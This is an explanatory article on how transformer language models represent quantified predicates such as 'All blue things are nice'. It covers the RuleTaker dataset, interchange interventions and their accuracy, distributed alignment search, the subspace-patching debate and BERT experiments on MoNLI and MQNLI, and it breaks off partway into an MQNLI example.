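# How transformer language models represent quantified predicates across layers

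## Quantified predicates and the layers of a transformer

A quantified predicate is a property that a sentence attributes to all or some members of a class, such as "nice" in "All blue things are nice". Transformer language models process such a sentence in layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every word. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these models, want to know where a model stores the predicate while it computes an answer. Later layers might read a stored copy, use a copy at another word, or recompute the information.

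The experiments tend to use short, artificial texts. A typical one has a rule, a fact and a question:

> All blue things are nice. Dave is blue. Is Dave nice?

In the rule "all blue things are nice", "all" is the quantifier, "blue things" names the class and "nice" is the predicate. Concluding that Dave is nice takes two steps. The first applies the rule to Dave, which gives "if Dave is blue, he is nice". The second combines this with the fact that Dave is blue. If "some" replaces "all", the first step fails, because some blue things can be nice without Dave being one of them, and the right answer becomes "unknown".

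### "All", "some" and "if"

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantifiers and Quantification* (2014), an English word like "all" or "some" first combines with a noun and any adjectives modifying it, and the resulting phrase then combines with a predicate. Some linguists use a notation that shows these three parts separately. In LibreTexts' *Quantifiers in logical form*, "Everyone loves Snoopy" becomes [all x: PERSON(x)] LOVE(x,s). Similarly, the rule about blue things would be [all x: BLUE(x)] NICE(x).

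Standard first-order logic has no separate slot for the class. The formula ∀x A(x) means that A holds for all objects in the universe, and ∃x A(x) means that it holds for some, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantifiers, generalized* (1998) has it. The class therefore has to go inside A:

- All blue things are nice: ∀x (Blue(x) → Nice(x))
- Some blue things are nice: ∃x (Blue(x) ∧ Nice(x))

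The arrow means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". Swapping them gives the wrong meanings. With ∧, the first sentence would mean "Everything is blue and nice", which is far too strong. If the second used an arrow, it would be true whenever even one thing was not blue, because in logic a conditional with a false condition is true.

The sentence "If something is blue, then it is nice" also has the formula ∀x (Blue(x) → Nice(x)), because it makes a claim about anything that is blue, even though "something" looks existential. Like the "all" sentence, it is false exactly when there is a blue thing that is not nice. A system that used only logical content would therefore treat the two sentences the same way. *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports that three small models process "all" and "if" very differently. The difference could come from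 the wording, the test or the way the models handle rules.

The equivalence does not hold for conditionals about one individual. The universal rule implies "If Dave is blue, then he is nice", but is not implied by it. Chauhan and colleagues illustrate their conditional test with a weaker sentence of this kind, "If Dave is nice then he is happy", so their "all" and "if" examples do not quite match in logical content.

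### From tokens to an answer

Most of the models are decoders, transformers that process text from left to right. A decoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If each word is one token, the example has fourteen tokens. The predicate "nice" is token 5, and the full stop after it is token 6. In the question, "nice" is token 13 and the question mark is token 14.

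Each token starts out as a vector that depends on the word and its position. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vector at one token after one layer is an activation. Each layer adds to the existing vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel through which all layers communicate.

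A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network, then processes each token by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step. With xᵢ for the vector at token i in a decoder:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x′ᵢ + MLP(x′ᵢ)

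Other tokens appear only in the first line, so any information about the rule's predicate in the vector at the question mark must have arrived through attention.

Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. In each head, every token yields a query, a key and a value, all of them linear functions of its current vector. One can think of the query as a search term and the key as a label. The head takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token it may read, divides by a constant and turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

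weight of token j for token i = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ≤ᵢ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then adds up the values in these proportions and writes the result, after one more linear step, into the current token's stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of where to read is separate from the choice of what to copy. A head at the question mark could put all its weight on "nice" and bring over the word's meaning, or only the fact that a rule ends there.

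The sum in the formula stops at token i because a decoder token can read only earlier tokens and itself. For the example this has some plain consequences:

- "All", "blue", "things" and "are" never receive anything about "nice", in any layer.
- "Nice" can read the four words before it. After a layer or two its vector may hold a good deal more than the word, such as the fact that the property belongs to blue things, and to all of them.
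- Every later token, from the full stop to the question mark, can read "nice".

The model produces its answer at the last token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model multiplies the final vector there by a matrix to get a score for each possible output. This calculation does not use the final vectors at the other thirteen tokens, so the predicate in the rule can affect the answer only if attention carries its information from token 5 to token 14, directly or through tokens in between.

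Each layer's attention heads read the previous layer's output, so the vector at token 5, "nice", can no longer affect the answer once the last layer's attention has run. Overwriting the last layer's output at that token with any other vector would not change the answer.

### Maintained, moved or recomputed

Within these constraints a model could handle the predicate in at least three ways.

The model could maintain a predicate's information at the predicate's own token, where later layers read it. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the residual stream persists unless some layer removes it, so maintaining the predicate takes no extra computation. In a twelve-layer model, for example, the vector at "nice" might still contain the predicate after layer 8. A layer 9 head at the question mark could then find that token by its key and copy the predicate across. However, the same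 researchers saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons remove what earlier layers wrote.

The predicate could also be moved. For example, an attention head at the full stop in layer 3 might copy "blue things are nice" from the sentence, and every later layer that needs the rule would read it from the full stop. After that, changing the vector at the full stop would have an effect, but changing the one at "nice" would not. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with whole sentences in GPT-2, a small decoder, with information being "transferred" to the full stop in the early layers.

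A recomputed predicate is harder to picture, because the word "nice" enters the rule at only one token and no layer can derive it from nothing. But a model can derive the connection between the predicate and its class twice. For example, layer 4 might compute at the full stop that blue things are nice. If layer 9 doesn't use that result, its heads at the question mark can read "blue" and "nice" in the rule again and reconnect them.

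This makes it hard to distinguish recomputed predicates from maintained ones. In both cases a late layer reads from token 5, so replacing the whole vector there would disrupt both. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to know whether the late layer reads the bare word or a finished result from that token.

The possibilities can coexist. Attention copies information without deleting it, so the original predicate is normally still in place after a head has written it to the full stop. One head may read the copy while another reads the original, and another part of the model may rebuild the connection from the separate words. The predicate counts as moved only if the model no longer depends on the original. A model could also use different methods in its early and later layers, and models that differ in size or training could use different methods.

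### Probes and interventions

Researchers often look for information in a model by training a probe, a classifier that predicts some property of the input from the model's activations. A probe is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant and uses the result to choose a label. In the example, one could collect activations at token 5 from many prompts and train a probe to distinguish "nice" from "great".

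Such a probe would probably do very well in most layers, but this would be little evidence that the model uses the information the probe finds. The original word vector is part of the running sum, so traces of it are likely to remain even if no later head uses them. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that later computation never uses. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the property. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) present a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, plays no part in the output.

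Trained models show the same gap. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final layer in cases where the model had just given a wrong answer. The probe recovered the correct answer 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studied which broader concept a word falls under, which is closer to the topic of classes and members. Linear methods could decode this in all four models tested, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, pushing activations along the directions these methods found often only weakly affected the words the model predicted.

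Probes can also miss locations that affect a model's prediction, so a failed probe does not prove that a location is irrelevant. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that had to count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the object tokens flipped the prediction, although probes found little there. In the last layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the object tokens, but replacing their activations did not change the prediction.

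To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to change something inside it and watch the output. One early method, amnesic probing, removes the information that a probe has found and measures how behaviour changes. The work that introduced it found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how important the information is for the task, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts. However, behaviour can stay the same after removal even if the model was using the information, because the model may have a second copy. This is a concern for a predicate that may be represented both at its own word and at a full stop. In an interchange intervention, researchers instead replace an activation with one from another prompt and check whether the answer changes to match.

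### The RuleTaker dataset

Much of the evidence on rules like "All blue things are nice" comes from the RuleTaker dataset. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced it to test whether transformers can learn to reason with rules stated in English. Each item has facts, rules and a statement to judge as true or false. In one example, Bob is big, and the rules include "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green". The statement "Bob is green" follows in two steps, so it is true.

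A program generates the items. It creates a small theory in logical form, with 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules, derives everything that follows, picks statements to ask about, and translates the theory and statements into English with templates. It combines names and adjectives from small pools arbitrarily, so a model cannot rely on prior knowledge about the world. Clark and colleagues made versions that need chains of up to five rules, and the models they trained got about 99% of the answers right. The researchers left open whether this counts as "reasoning".

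Every RuleTaker rule with a variable is universally quantified. When a rule involves only adjectives, the program picks one of three wordings at random: "If someone is rough then they are green", "All rough people are green" or "Rough people are green". Training on RuleTaker therefore gives a model strong evidence that the wordings are interchangeable. But the "if" rules are more varied, because only they can express relations, as in "If someone is furry then they like the cat", and about a fifth of the generated rules start from a named individual instead of a variable. Some of any difference between "all" and "if" could come from this mixture. The dataset has no existential statements, so results from RuleTaker leave "some" untested. "Someone" and "something" occur only in "if" clauses, where they have universal force.

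The original items are answered true or false under a closed-world assumption, which treats whatever the text does not prove as false. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) added an open-world version, in which a statement is false only if the text proves its negation, and "unknown" if the text proves neither the statement nor its negation. If all we know is that Dave is green and rough, and no rule makes such people blue, then "Dave is blue" is false in the original version and unknown in the open-world version. Chauhan and colleagues use the three answers True, False and Unknown.

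RuleTaker is an easy test of deduction. Richardson and Sabharwal (2021), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, found that the standard dataset contains only the simplest kind of problem, which well-known algorithms solve quickly by applying one rule after another. This simplicity helps when studying where a model represents a predicate, because the correct chain of steps is known exactly, but it also allows shortcuts. In the example about Dave, "nice" occurs in both the rule and the question, and "blue" occurs in both the rule and the fact. A model could answer many questions by matching repeated words, and then the information that moves from token 5 to the question mark might be little more than that a word has appeared before.

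## Interchange interventions and what their accuracy measures

An interchange intervention uses two prompts. The model answers the base prompt, and the override prompt supplies a replacement for one piece of the model's internal state. For one token and one layer, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the override prompt and save the activation at the chosen token and layer.
2. Run the model on the base prompt up to the same layer.
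3. Replace the activation at the corresponding token with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record the answer.

Many researchers call interchange interventions "activation patching". *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) groups them with path patching and causal tracing, which build on the same logic.

The new answer is hard to interpret without a prediction of what it should be. Geiger and colleagues derive the prediction from a hypothesis about the network's algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers x, y and z, and the hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, stores the sum at some location L, and then adds z. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives 6. If we run the network on (4, 5, 6), save the value at L, and insert it at L in the base run, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 if the hypothesis is right.

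If L held only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if the network did not use L at all, the output would still be 6. But the choice of inputs matters. With (2, 1, 6) as the second input, x + y is 3 in both runs, so the output would be 6 whether L holds x + y or the network does not use L.

If the hypothesis were exactly right, the prediction would hold for every pair of inputs. Trained networks rarely behave so neatly, so researchers report the share of pairs for which it holds. This is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For N pairs, with yᵢ the model's answer after the replacement in pair i and ŷᵢ the expected answer:

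IIA = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = ŷᵢ]

The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 100% for every variable in the hypothesised algorithm indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and in the network. However, Muratore and Mathis point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) that IIA uses only the algorithm's output. Two algorithms that predict the same answers therefore get the same score.

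### Replacing "nice" with "great"

Chauhan and colleagues apply the method to predicates, using the base sentence "All blue things are nice" and the override sentence "All green things are great". They replace the activation at "nice" with the one at "great" and ask "Are all blue things great?" Without the replacement, the right answer is Unknown. If the replacement changes the predicate to "great", the model should answer True, as if the base sentence were "All blue things are great".

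The saved vector may encode more than the predicate, though, because each layer can add information about "green" from earlier in the sentence to the vector at "great". If the vector comes to represent something like "great, of green things", the model may not apply "great" to blue things, even if later layers make heavy use of that vector. IIA could therefore fall with depth because the classes don't match, rather than because the model has stopped using the predicate. An override sentence with the same class, "All blue things are great", would avoid this problem.

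Chauhan and colleagues define the expected answer as the one the model would give if it fully adopted the logic of the override prompt. Taken literally, this means answering from "All green things are great", so the expected answer about blue things is Unknown, the same as before the replacement. This pair would then count as a success even if the replacement did nothing. If instead only the predicate carries over, the expected answer is True.

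### What a curve over layers can mean

Repeating the intervention at every layer shows how IIA changes with depth. The four predictions below follow from how a decoder works, not from a published study. They apply to replacements made at the predicate in the rule, which is never the last token of the prompt.

Suppose a ten-layer model that answers every prompt correctly is tested on 100 pairs of prompts. In 40 pairs, the model's answer without the replacement already matches the answer expected with it, so a replacement with no effect would score 40%, which is the baseline agreement.

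Before any layer has run, swapping the vector of "nice" for that of "great" is the same as editing the word. This is still almost true after a layer or two, because little information about the old word has moved to later tokens. IIA in the first layers should therefore approach the model's task accuracy, here 100%. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, likewise describes IIA as "highly constrained by task performance". Task accuracy isn't a strict ceiling, however, since IIA dropped but stayed far above zero on 1,000 examples that Alpaca got wrong.

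*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that replacing the activations at every position of one layer has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input, provided the two prompts line up token by token. Replacing only one position at a later layer may not have the same effect. In one of the paper's examples, two movie reviews differ in an adjective and a verb. Replacing the activations of either word alone at layer 2 moves the answer about half as far as replacing the whole layer, because the other word keeps its original activations.

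Replacing the last layer's output at the predicate cannot affect the answer, so all 100 answers stay the same, and 40 of them count as successes. The last point on the curve therefore measures baseline agreement without a separate experiment. This only works if the study replaces layer outputs, as Chauhan and colleagues do. If it replaced the input to the last layer, the new vector could still affect the answer through that layer's attention.

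Between these two ends, the shape depends on when the model reads the predicate. Suppose all ten layers read it and contribute equally. A replacement after layer 3 comes too late for the first three readings and affects only the other seven. If the share of changeable answers that flip is proportional to the number of readings affected, then after layer k:

IIA = 40% + 60% × (10 − k)/10

The curve falls steadily from 100% to 40%. It does not stay level, even though the model uses the predicate equally in every layer.

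Suppose that only layer 8 reads the predicate. A replacement affects the output only if it is made before that layer, so the accuracy curve stays at 100% up to layer 8 and then drops to 40%.

| Replacement after layer | Ten equal readings, all pairs | Ten equal readings, changeable pairs | One reading in layer 8, all pairs | One reading in layer 8, changeable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before any layer) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
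| 2 | 88% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 70% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 58% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 52% | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| 10 | 40% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

Real curves will be less tidy. An answer is a choice between labels, so it flips only when the new readings outweigh the old ones. If every pair flipped at the same balance, ten equal readings would also produce a sudden drop, around the middle layers. The curve falls steadily only if pairs differ in how easily they flip. A sudden drop is therefore good evidence that the predicate's token stops affecting the answer around that depth, but weaker evidence that only one layer reads it.

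None of these patterns is flat, but Chauhan and colleagues found flat predicate curves in two of their three models. A curve may stay at baseline agreement from the middle layers to the last because the model has already finished using that token. This doesn't explain a curve that is flat all the way back to the first layer, where replacing the vector is nearly the same as editing the word. In that case, the model may ignore the word, or the pairs or the scoring may be unable to register the change.

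### Scoring only the pairs that can change

The simplest way to correct for baseline agreement is to score only pairs whose expected answer differs from the answer without the intervention. In the table, this lowers the score of an intervention that has no effect from 40% to zero.

There is precedent for measuring success on pairs where the intervention should change the output. In 2021 Geiger and colleagues called a pair "impactful" if the intervention changes the output of the hypothesised algorithm, and they reported success rates for these interventions. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) uses only pairs whose expected output differs from the original output, and plots the share of outputs that flip at each layer.

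*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests where models represent the carried one in two-digit addition. Half of its pairs are chosen at random, and swapping the carry changes the expected answer in only half of those. In the remaining pairs, the expected answer always changes. A replacement with no effect would therefore score about 25%. For Gemma-2 2B, the tested methods averaged between 30% and 33% across layers, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance level. Someone who saw only the 33% might think that a method had found the carry a third of the time.

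If a paper reports only the overall IIA and the baseline agreement, one can estimate the share of changeable pairs that flipped as (IIA − baseline)/(1 − baseline). An IIA of 70% with a baseline of 40% gives 50%. This assumes that the replacement leaves the other pairs correct. A replacement that disrupts the model's processing can make those pairs incorrect, and IIA can then fall below baseline agreement.

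Pairs whose answer should not change still provide a separate test of whether an intervention is specific. In Muratore and Mathis's example, replacing the information about a city's continent should change the answer to a question about its continent but not to one about its language.

Scoring changeable pairs leaves another problem. If every expected answer is True, any disturbance that pushes the model towards True will look like a success. The test should therefore also include questions such as "Are all blue things nice?", where the answer should change from True to Unknown. Chauhan and colleagues include both kinds of question, one to check that the new information has arrived and the other to check that the old information has gone. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) is stricter and counts a pair as consistent only if the replacement works in both directions, from the first prompt into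 the second and back. It also argues against relying on one overall IIA, which does not show which inputs the hypothesis fails on.

### Telling maintained from recomputed information

Suppose that replacing the predicate token's activation after layer 8 makes the model answer "great" questions correctly, and that the scoring is fair. Some later component must still depend on that token, but it could be using either an already formed link to "blue things" or only the word itself. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) depends only on the model's answer, so it cannot distinguish a predicate the model maintains across layers from one it recomputes, however many pairs we test.

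Further steps can narrow it down, starting with who reads the token and when:

- Block attention. Set the weights that later tokens give to "nice" to zero in chosen layers. If the model still answers correctly with layers 6 to 10 blocked, it doesn't need to read the predicate there.
- Patch a single path. Give the new vector only to one head, such as a layer 9 head at the question mark, and the original vector to everything else.
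- Hold other tokens fixed. Replace the vector at "nice", but keep the tokens between it and the final question mark at their base-run values. Any remaining effect must have gone directly from "nice" to the question mark.

Later components sometimes compensate for a blocked one, so the model may normally use a route even if its answer stays the same when that route is blocked.

One can also freeze the attention weights, as Tanyel and Ayvaz do, by keeping every later weight at its value from the unaltered run. Heads can then copy different information, but the attention they give each position stays fixed. This would be useful in the "great" example, where the question repeats the new predicate. Heads could attend from "great" in the question to the rule simply because the two words now match, and freezing the weights would remove that part of the effect.

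Suppose these steps show that a layer 9 head at the question mark reads "nice" directly. We could test what information it reads by keeping the word and changing only the class. With "All blue things are nice" as the base and "All green things are nice" as the override, we would replace the base's vector at "nice" after layer 8 with the override's, and ask "Are all blue things nice?" The answer should move away from True if the head relies on information about which class is nice, and stay True if it relies only on the word itself.

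It would also stay True if the model only noticed that "nice" occurs twice. A second step, blocking attention to "blue" from layer 9 onwards, can distinguish these possibilities. It should impair a model that reconnects the two words at that point, but not one that matches repeated words. Neither step is difficult, and together they would test recomputation far more directly than a curve can.

### Replacing part of a vector

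Replacing a whole vector transfers everything in it, including the word, its class and its position. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to replace only the part that carries one variable. DAS looks for a subspace, a set of directions within the vector's space, and swaps only the component along those directions:

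new x = x_base + PPᵀ(x_override − x_base)

The columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors. Gradient descent adjusts them so that the answers after the swap match the expected ones as closely as possible.

A small network from the same paper makes clear why individual neurons aren't enough. It computes "a and b", where a and b are 0 or 1, with two neurons:

- h₁ = 0.94a − 0.34b
- h₂ = 0.34a + 0.94b

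The output is True if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose we think h₁ represents a. The base input (0, 1) gives h₁ = −0.34 and h₂ = 0.94, and the override input (1, 1) gives h₁ = 0.60. Putting the new h₁ into the base run should turn "false and true" into "true and true", which would make the output True. But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output remains False.

The network represents *a* along the direction (0.94, 0.34) rather than in a single neuron. Swapping the component along that direction moves the base vector to (0.60, 1.28), which raises the sum to 1.88 and changes the output to True.

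The paper's language experiment used a model trained to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word. DAS found a subspace with 100% IIA for the relation between the two words, such as "dog entails mammal", but further analysis showed that the subspace split into two parts, which represented the identities of the two words. A subspace can therefore score perfectly for a relation while representing only the items it relates. Similarly, a subspace that appears to represent "blue things are nice" might represent only "blue" and "nice".

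DAS often isolates a variable better than whole-vector replacement. Mueller and colleagues tested both on multiple-choice questions, where the variable was the position of the correct option. In Llama-3.1 8B, DAS averaged 78% IIA across layers, compared with 49% for whole-vector replacement.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can also show where information arrives. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses DAS to find which layer of GPT-2 brings the order of two names to the last token. In the unfinished test sentences, Mary and John go somewhere and John gives something to someone, whom GPT-2 should name as "Mary". IIA at the last token is about 11% at the input to layer 8, 48% at the output of that layer's attention, and 69% at the end of the layer. The IIA curve rises at the token that receives information and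 falls at the token that supplies it. Plotting both curves for a predicate could show whether the information passes through another token. It would have to if the curve at "nice" fell in layer 3 but the curve at the question mark rose only in layer 8.

### The objection to subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, argue that replacing a vector's component in a learned subspace can change the output as expected even when the model does not use that component to distinguish the prompts. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example. Suppose that switching prompts changes a vector by (1, 0), but the rest of the network reads only the second coordinate. Replacing the whole vector then has no effect. Replacing only the component along the diagonal does change the output, because the projection of (1, 0) onto the diagonal is (0.5,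 0.5), which changes the second coordinate by 0.5.

The diagonal combines what Makelov and colleagues call a disconnected direction, along which activations differ between the prompts without influencing the output, with a dormant one, along which activations can influence the output but normally don't vary. A method that searches for directions with large effects may well find such a combination.

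In GPT-2 Small, on the same task with two names, they found that replacing a whole MLP activation in layer 8 never flipped the prediction. A direction that DAS learned in the same place removed 46.7% of the gap between the scores of the two names, but only 13.5% after they took out the part of the direction that the next weights map to zero. A direction in the residual stream lost much less of its effect under the same correction, flipping 74.8% of predictions before it and 63.1% after. They conclude that replacing subspaces of the residual stream is safer.

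In reply to an earlier version of the paper, Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion", with some good arguments. The direction in the MLP flipped only 4.2% of predictions, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the original sentences right. They read this as a failure to find any structure, not as a misleading success. A large reduction in the score gap may also mean little. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half the gap is gone, but the prediction is the same.

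They also apply the test for illusions to a toy network where both sides agree on which unit carries the signal. The correct direction loses 80% of its effect, so the test can reject a true explanation. Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers, and both sides accept that a learned direction can have an effect the whole vector lacks. They disagree mostly about what to call these cases and how to detect them.

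Tanyel and Ayvaz show that replacing part of a vector commonly has a larger effect than replacing the whole vector, and explain why. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. Standard DAS training rewards larger effects and thus tends to select such parts. In six small models on a sentiment task, replacing one learned direction just before the output moved the answer between 2.0 and 4.8 times as far as replacing the entire vector. When they trained DAS to match the network's own effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend whole-vector replacement as the reference, and it seems sensible to require other evidence for any effect that exceeds it.

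This objection does not apply to Chauhan and colleagues' predicate experiment, which replaces whole vectors and has no learned components, but a related one does. The altered run combines a vector from one sentence with the context of another, and the model may never produce that combination by itself. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that interventions can push a model into unusual states and activate hidden pathways. Using prompts that differ in as few words as possible reduces this risk.

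### What a causal claim should disclose

Two position papers from 2026 argue that the field draws causal conclusions too freely. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want authors to do five things:

- state whether a claim is causal
- name the strategy that supports it
- list the assumptions behind it
- test at least one, or say what would count against it
- explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed

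Activation patching relies on three assumptions: the components studied account for all causal routes, the patch does not activate dormant routes, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest. A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) does not establish any of these. With distributed alignment search (DAS), a high IIA may also reflect a spurious match found by the optimiser.

Their evidence that researchers neglect this is only suggestive. None of the ten papers they deliberately picked had a section on such assumptions. They then extended the audit to 30 papers and again found no such section, but the coders of that sample worked from abstracts and basic metadata, which can hardly show whether a section exists. The coders also often disagreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.26). But the case for disclosure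 doesn't depend on these counts, because an unstated condition such as baseline agreement can change the meaning of a result.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to state the exact quantity they want to know, the kinds of intervention they use, and the set of explanations that their evidence cannot tell apart. In their view, changing an activation supports the claim that intervening there changes behaviour under the tested conditions, but not that one has found *the* mechanism or that the result will hold for other inputs.

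The predicate experiment could measure the share of changeable pairs that give the expected answer after a replacement at layer k. The intervention replaces the whole vector at one token with the corresponding vector from another sentence of the same form. It cannot distinguish, for example, between a link between "blue" and "nice" that the model maintains and one that a later layer recomputes. It therefore cannot establish that the model revisits the predicate in every layer.

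Lin and Liu consider the objection that interpretability is engineering and not causal science. They answer that researchers who think so can describe their results without causal language. Others may object that formal requirements are premature, to which Lin and Liu respond that they impose no particular framework and ask only for assumptions that the interventions already need. Formal requirements may also seem likely to produce boilerplate. Lin and Liu suggest that reviewers learn to distinguish real tests from checklists, though this is probably hard to do in practice.

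Joshi and colleagues consider a more serious alternative, pragmatic interpretability, which judges a method by measurable success at some task and gives less weight to whether the method explains the model. They see causal analysis as a complement that can be used to specify when this success should carry over to new cases. The pragmatic approach may be enough if the aim is to detect or change a behaviour, and a subspace that works through a dormant route could still be useful. But the approach offers little help in finding where a model represents a predicate, because several internal arrangements would work equally well for a user.

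## Testing BERT against a symbolic model of quantified inference

The first causal tests on quantified sentences used natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Starting in 2019, researchers at Stanford University built artificial NLI datasets that a short symbolic algorithm can solve completely. They trained networks on the data and tested whether the networks worked like the algorithm.

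The main network was a 12-layer version of BERT, a transformer in which each token can attend to all the others, including later ones, unlike in a decoder. It gives its answer at a marker token at the start of the input.

They wrote the algorithm as a set of variables and paired one variable at a time with a location in the network, given by a token and a layer. They then used interchange interventions to check whether the variable and the location behaved alike.

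### MoNLI: one noun and one negation

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, started with negation. "Dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance", so "not" reverses the direction of entailment. Some quantifiers also reverse it for the noun they apply to. "Dog" entails "animal", but "every animal is nice" entails "every dog is nice".

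The MoNLI dataset has 2,678 examples. The two sentences of each example differ in one noun, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. In 1,202 examples, the noun is in the scope of "not". For instance, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", and reversing the two sentences changes the label to neutral. Without "not", the two labels swap.

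BERT trained on a standard NLI dataset correctly labeled 94.4% of the examples without "not" but only 2.2% of those with it, answering as if the "not" weren't there. Further training on negated examples raised accuracy on examples with "not" to 90.0%, even though the test nouns did not appear in that training. The researchers ran their interventions on this retrained model.

The algorithm that solves MoNLI has a single intermediate variable, the relation between the two nouns. It reverses this relation if the sentences contain "not" and otherwise returns it unchanged. If BERT works this way, one of its vectors should encode the relation before any reversal. The researchers considered 36 locations for this vector, the 12 layers at each of three positions: the premise's noun, the hypothesis's noun and the opening [CLS] token.

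Suppose the base is a negated example that goes from "trees" to "elms", so the answer is entailment. The override goes from "pugs" to "dogs", the opposite relation. Replacing the base's relation vector with the override's should change the answer to neutral, because the base still contains "not". If the two relations were the same, the answer should not change.

Testing all pairs of examples at all 36 locations would have taken almost 300 million interventions. The researchers instead sampled pairs at every location, then tested all of the about 7 million pairs at the most promising location, layer 3 at the hypothesis's noun.

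The researchers looked for subsets of examples in which BERT matches the algorithm for every pair, whichever example is the base and whichever is the override. A greedy search found four large, separate subsets, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. They didn't report the overall share of pairs for which BERT matched the algorithm.

The four subsets together contain 245 examples, or 9% of MoNLI, and the largest contains less than 4%. They cover about 17,000 of the 7 million ordered pairs, or 0.2%. The measure is strict, however, since one failed pair keeps two examples out of the same subset, and many pairs outside the subsets may have worked too. The researchers also note that the search may have missed larger subsets and that BERT may store the relation in different places for different inputs.

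The researchers compare the result with chance. If each intervention had a random effect, the expected number of subsets with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸. But a replacement with no effect would match the algorithm whenever base and override have the same relation, so it could produce a subset of up to half the dataset. They exclude this case by requiring both relations in a subset, so that every example has at least one partner with which the swap must change the answer.

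The largest subset uses only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns in MoNLI. Geiger and colleagues take this as a sign that the subset reflects a coherent area of meaning, not a random sample. The small number of nouns could also mean that the vector mixes the relation with the words themselves. A vector that held only "the first noun is more general" should transfer as well between examples about trees and dogs as between examples about two kinds of dog.

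### A tree for sentences with two quantifiers

MoNLI varies only negation. The Multiply Quantified NLI dataset (MQNLI) varies the quantifiers as well. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, created it from one template:

quantifier – adjective – noun – (does not) – adverb – verb – quantifier – adjective – noun

Each quantifier can be "every", "not every", "some" or "no". The adjectives, the adverb and the negation are optional, and each kind of content word has 100 options, which gives more than 10²⁶ possible sentence pairs. Two different content words in the same position always count as unrelated, so the difficulty comes from the quantifiers, the negation and the optional modifiers.

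The algorithm for MQNLI compares the two sentences phrase by phrase, starting with single words and working up a tree. At each point it stores one of seven relations between the aligned phrases. These relations include equivalence ("couch" and "sofa"), entailment ("crow" and "bird"), its reverse, and alternation, which holds between phrases that exclude each other but don't together cover every case ("cat" and "dog").

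Quantifiers turn relations between smaller phrases into relations between larger ones. If X and Y stand in relation R, then f(X) and g(Y) stand in relation P(R), where the function P depends on f and g. For example, "animal" and "dog" stand in reverse entailment. Adding "every" to the first and "some" to the second produces entailment, because "every animal is nice" entails "some dog is nice" as long as dogs exist.

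Take the premise "Every baker eats no bread" and the hypothesis "No angry baker eats no bread":

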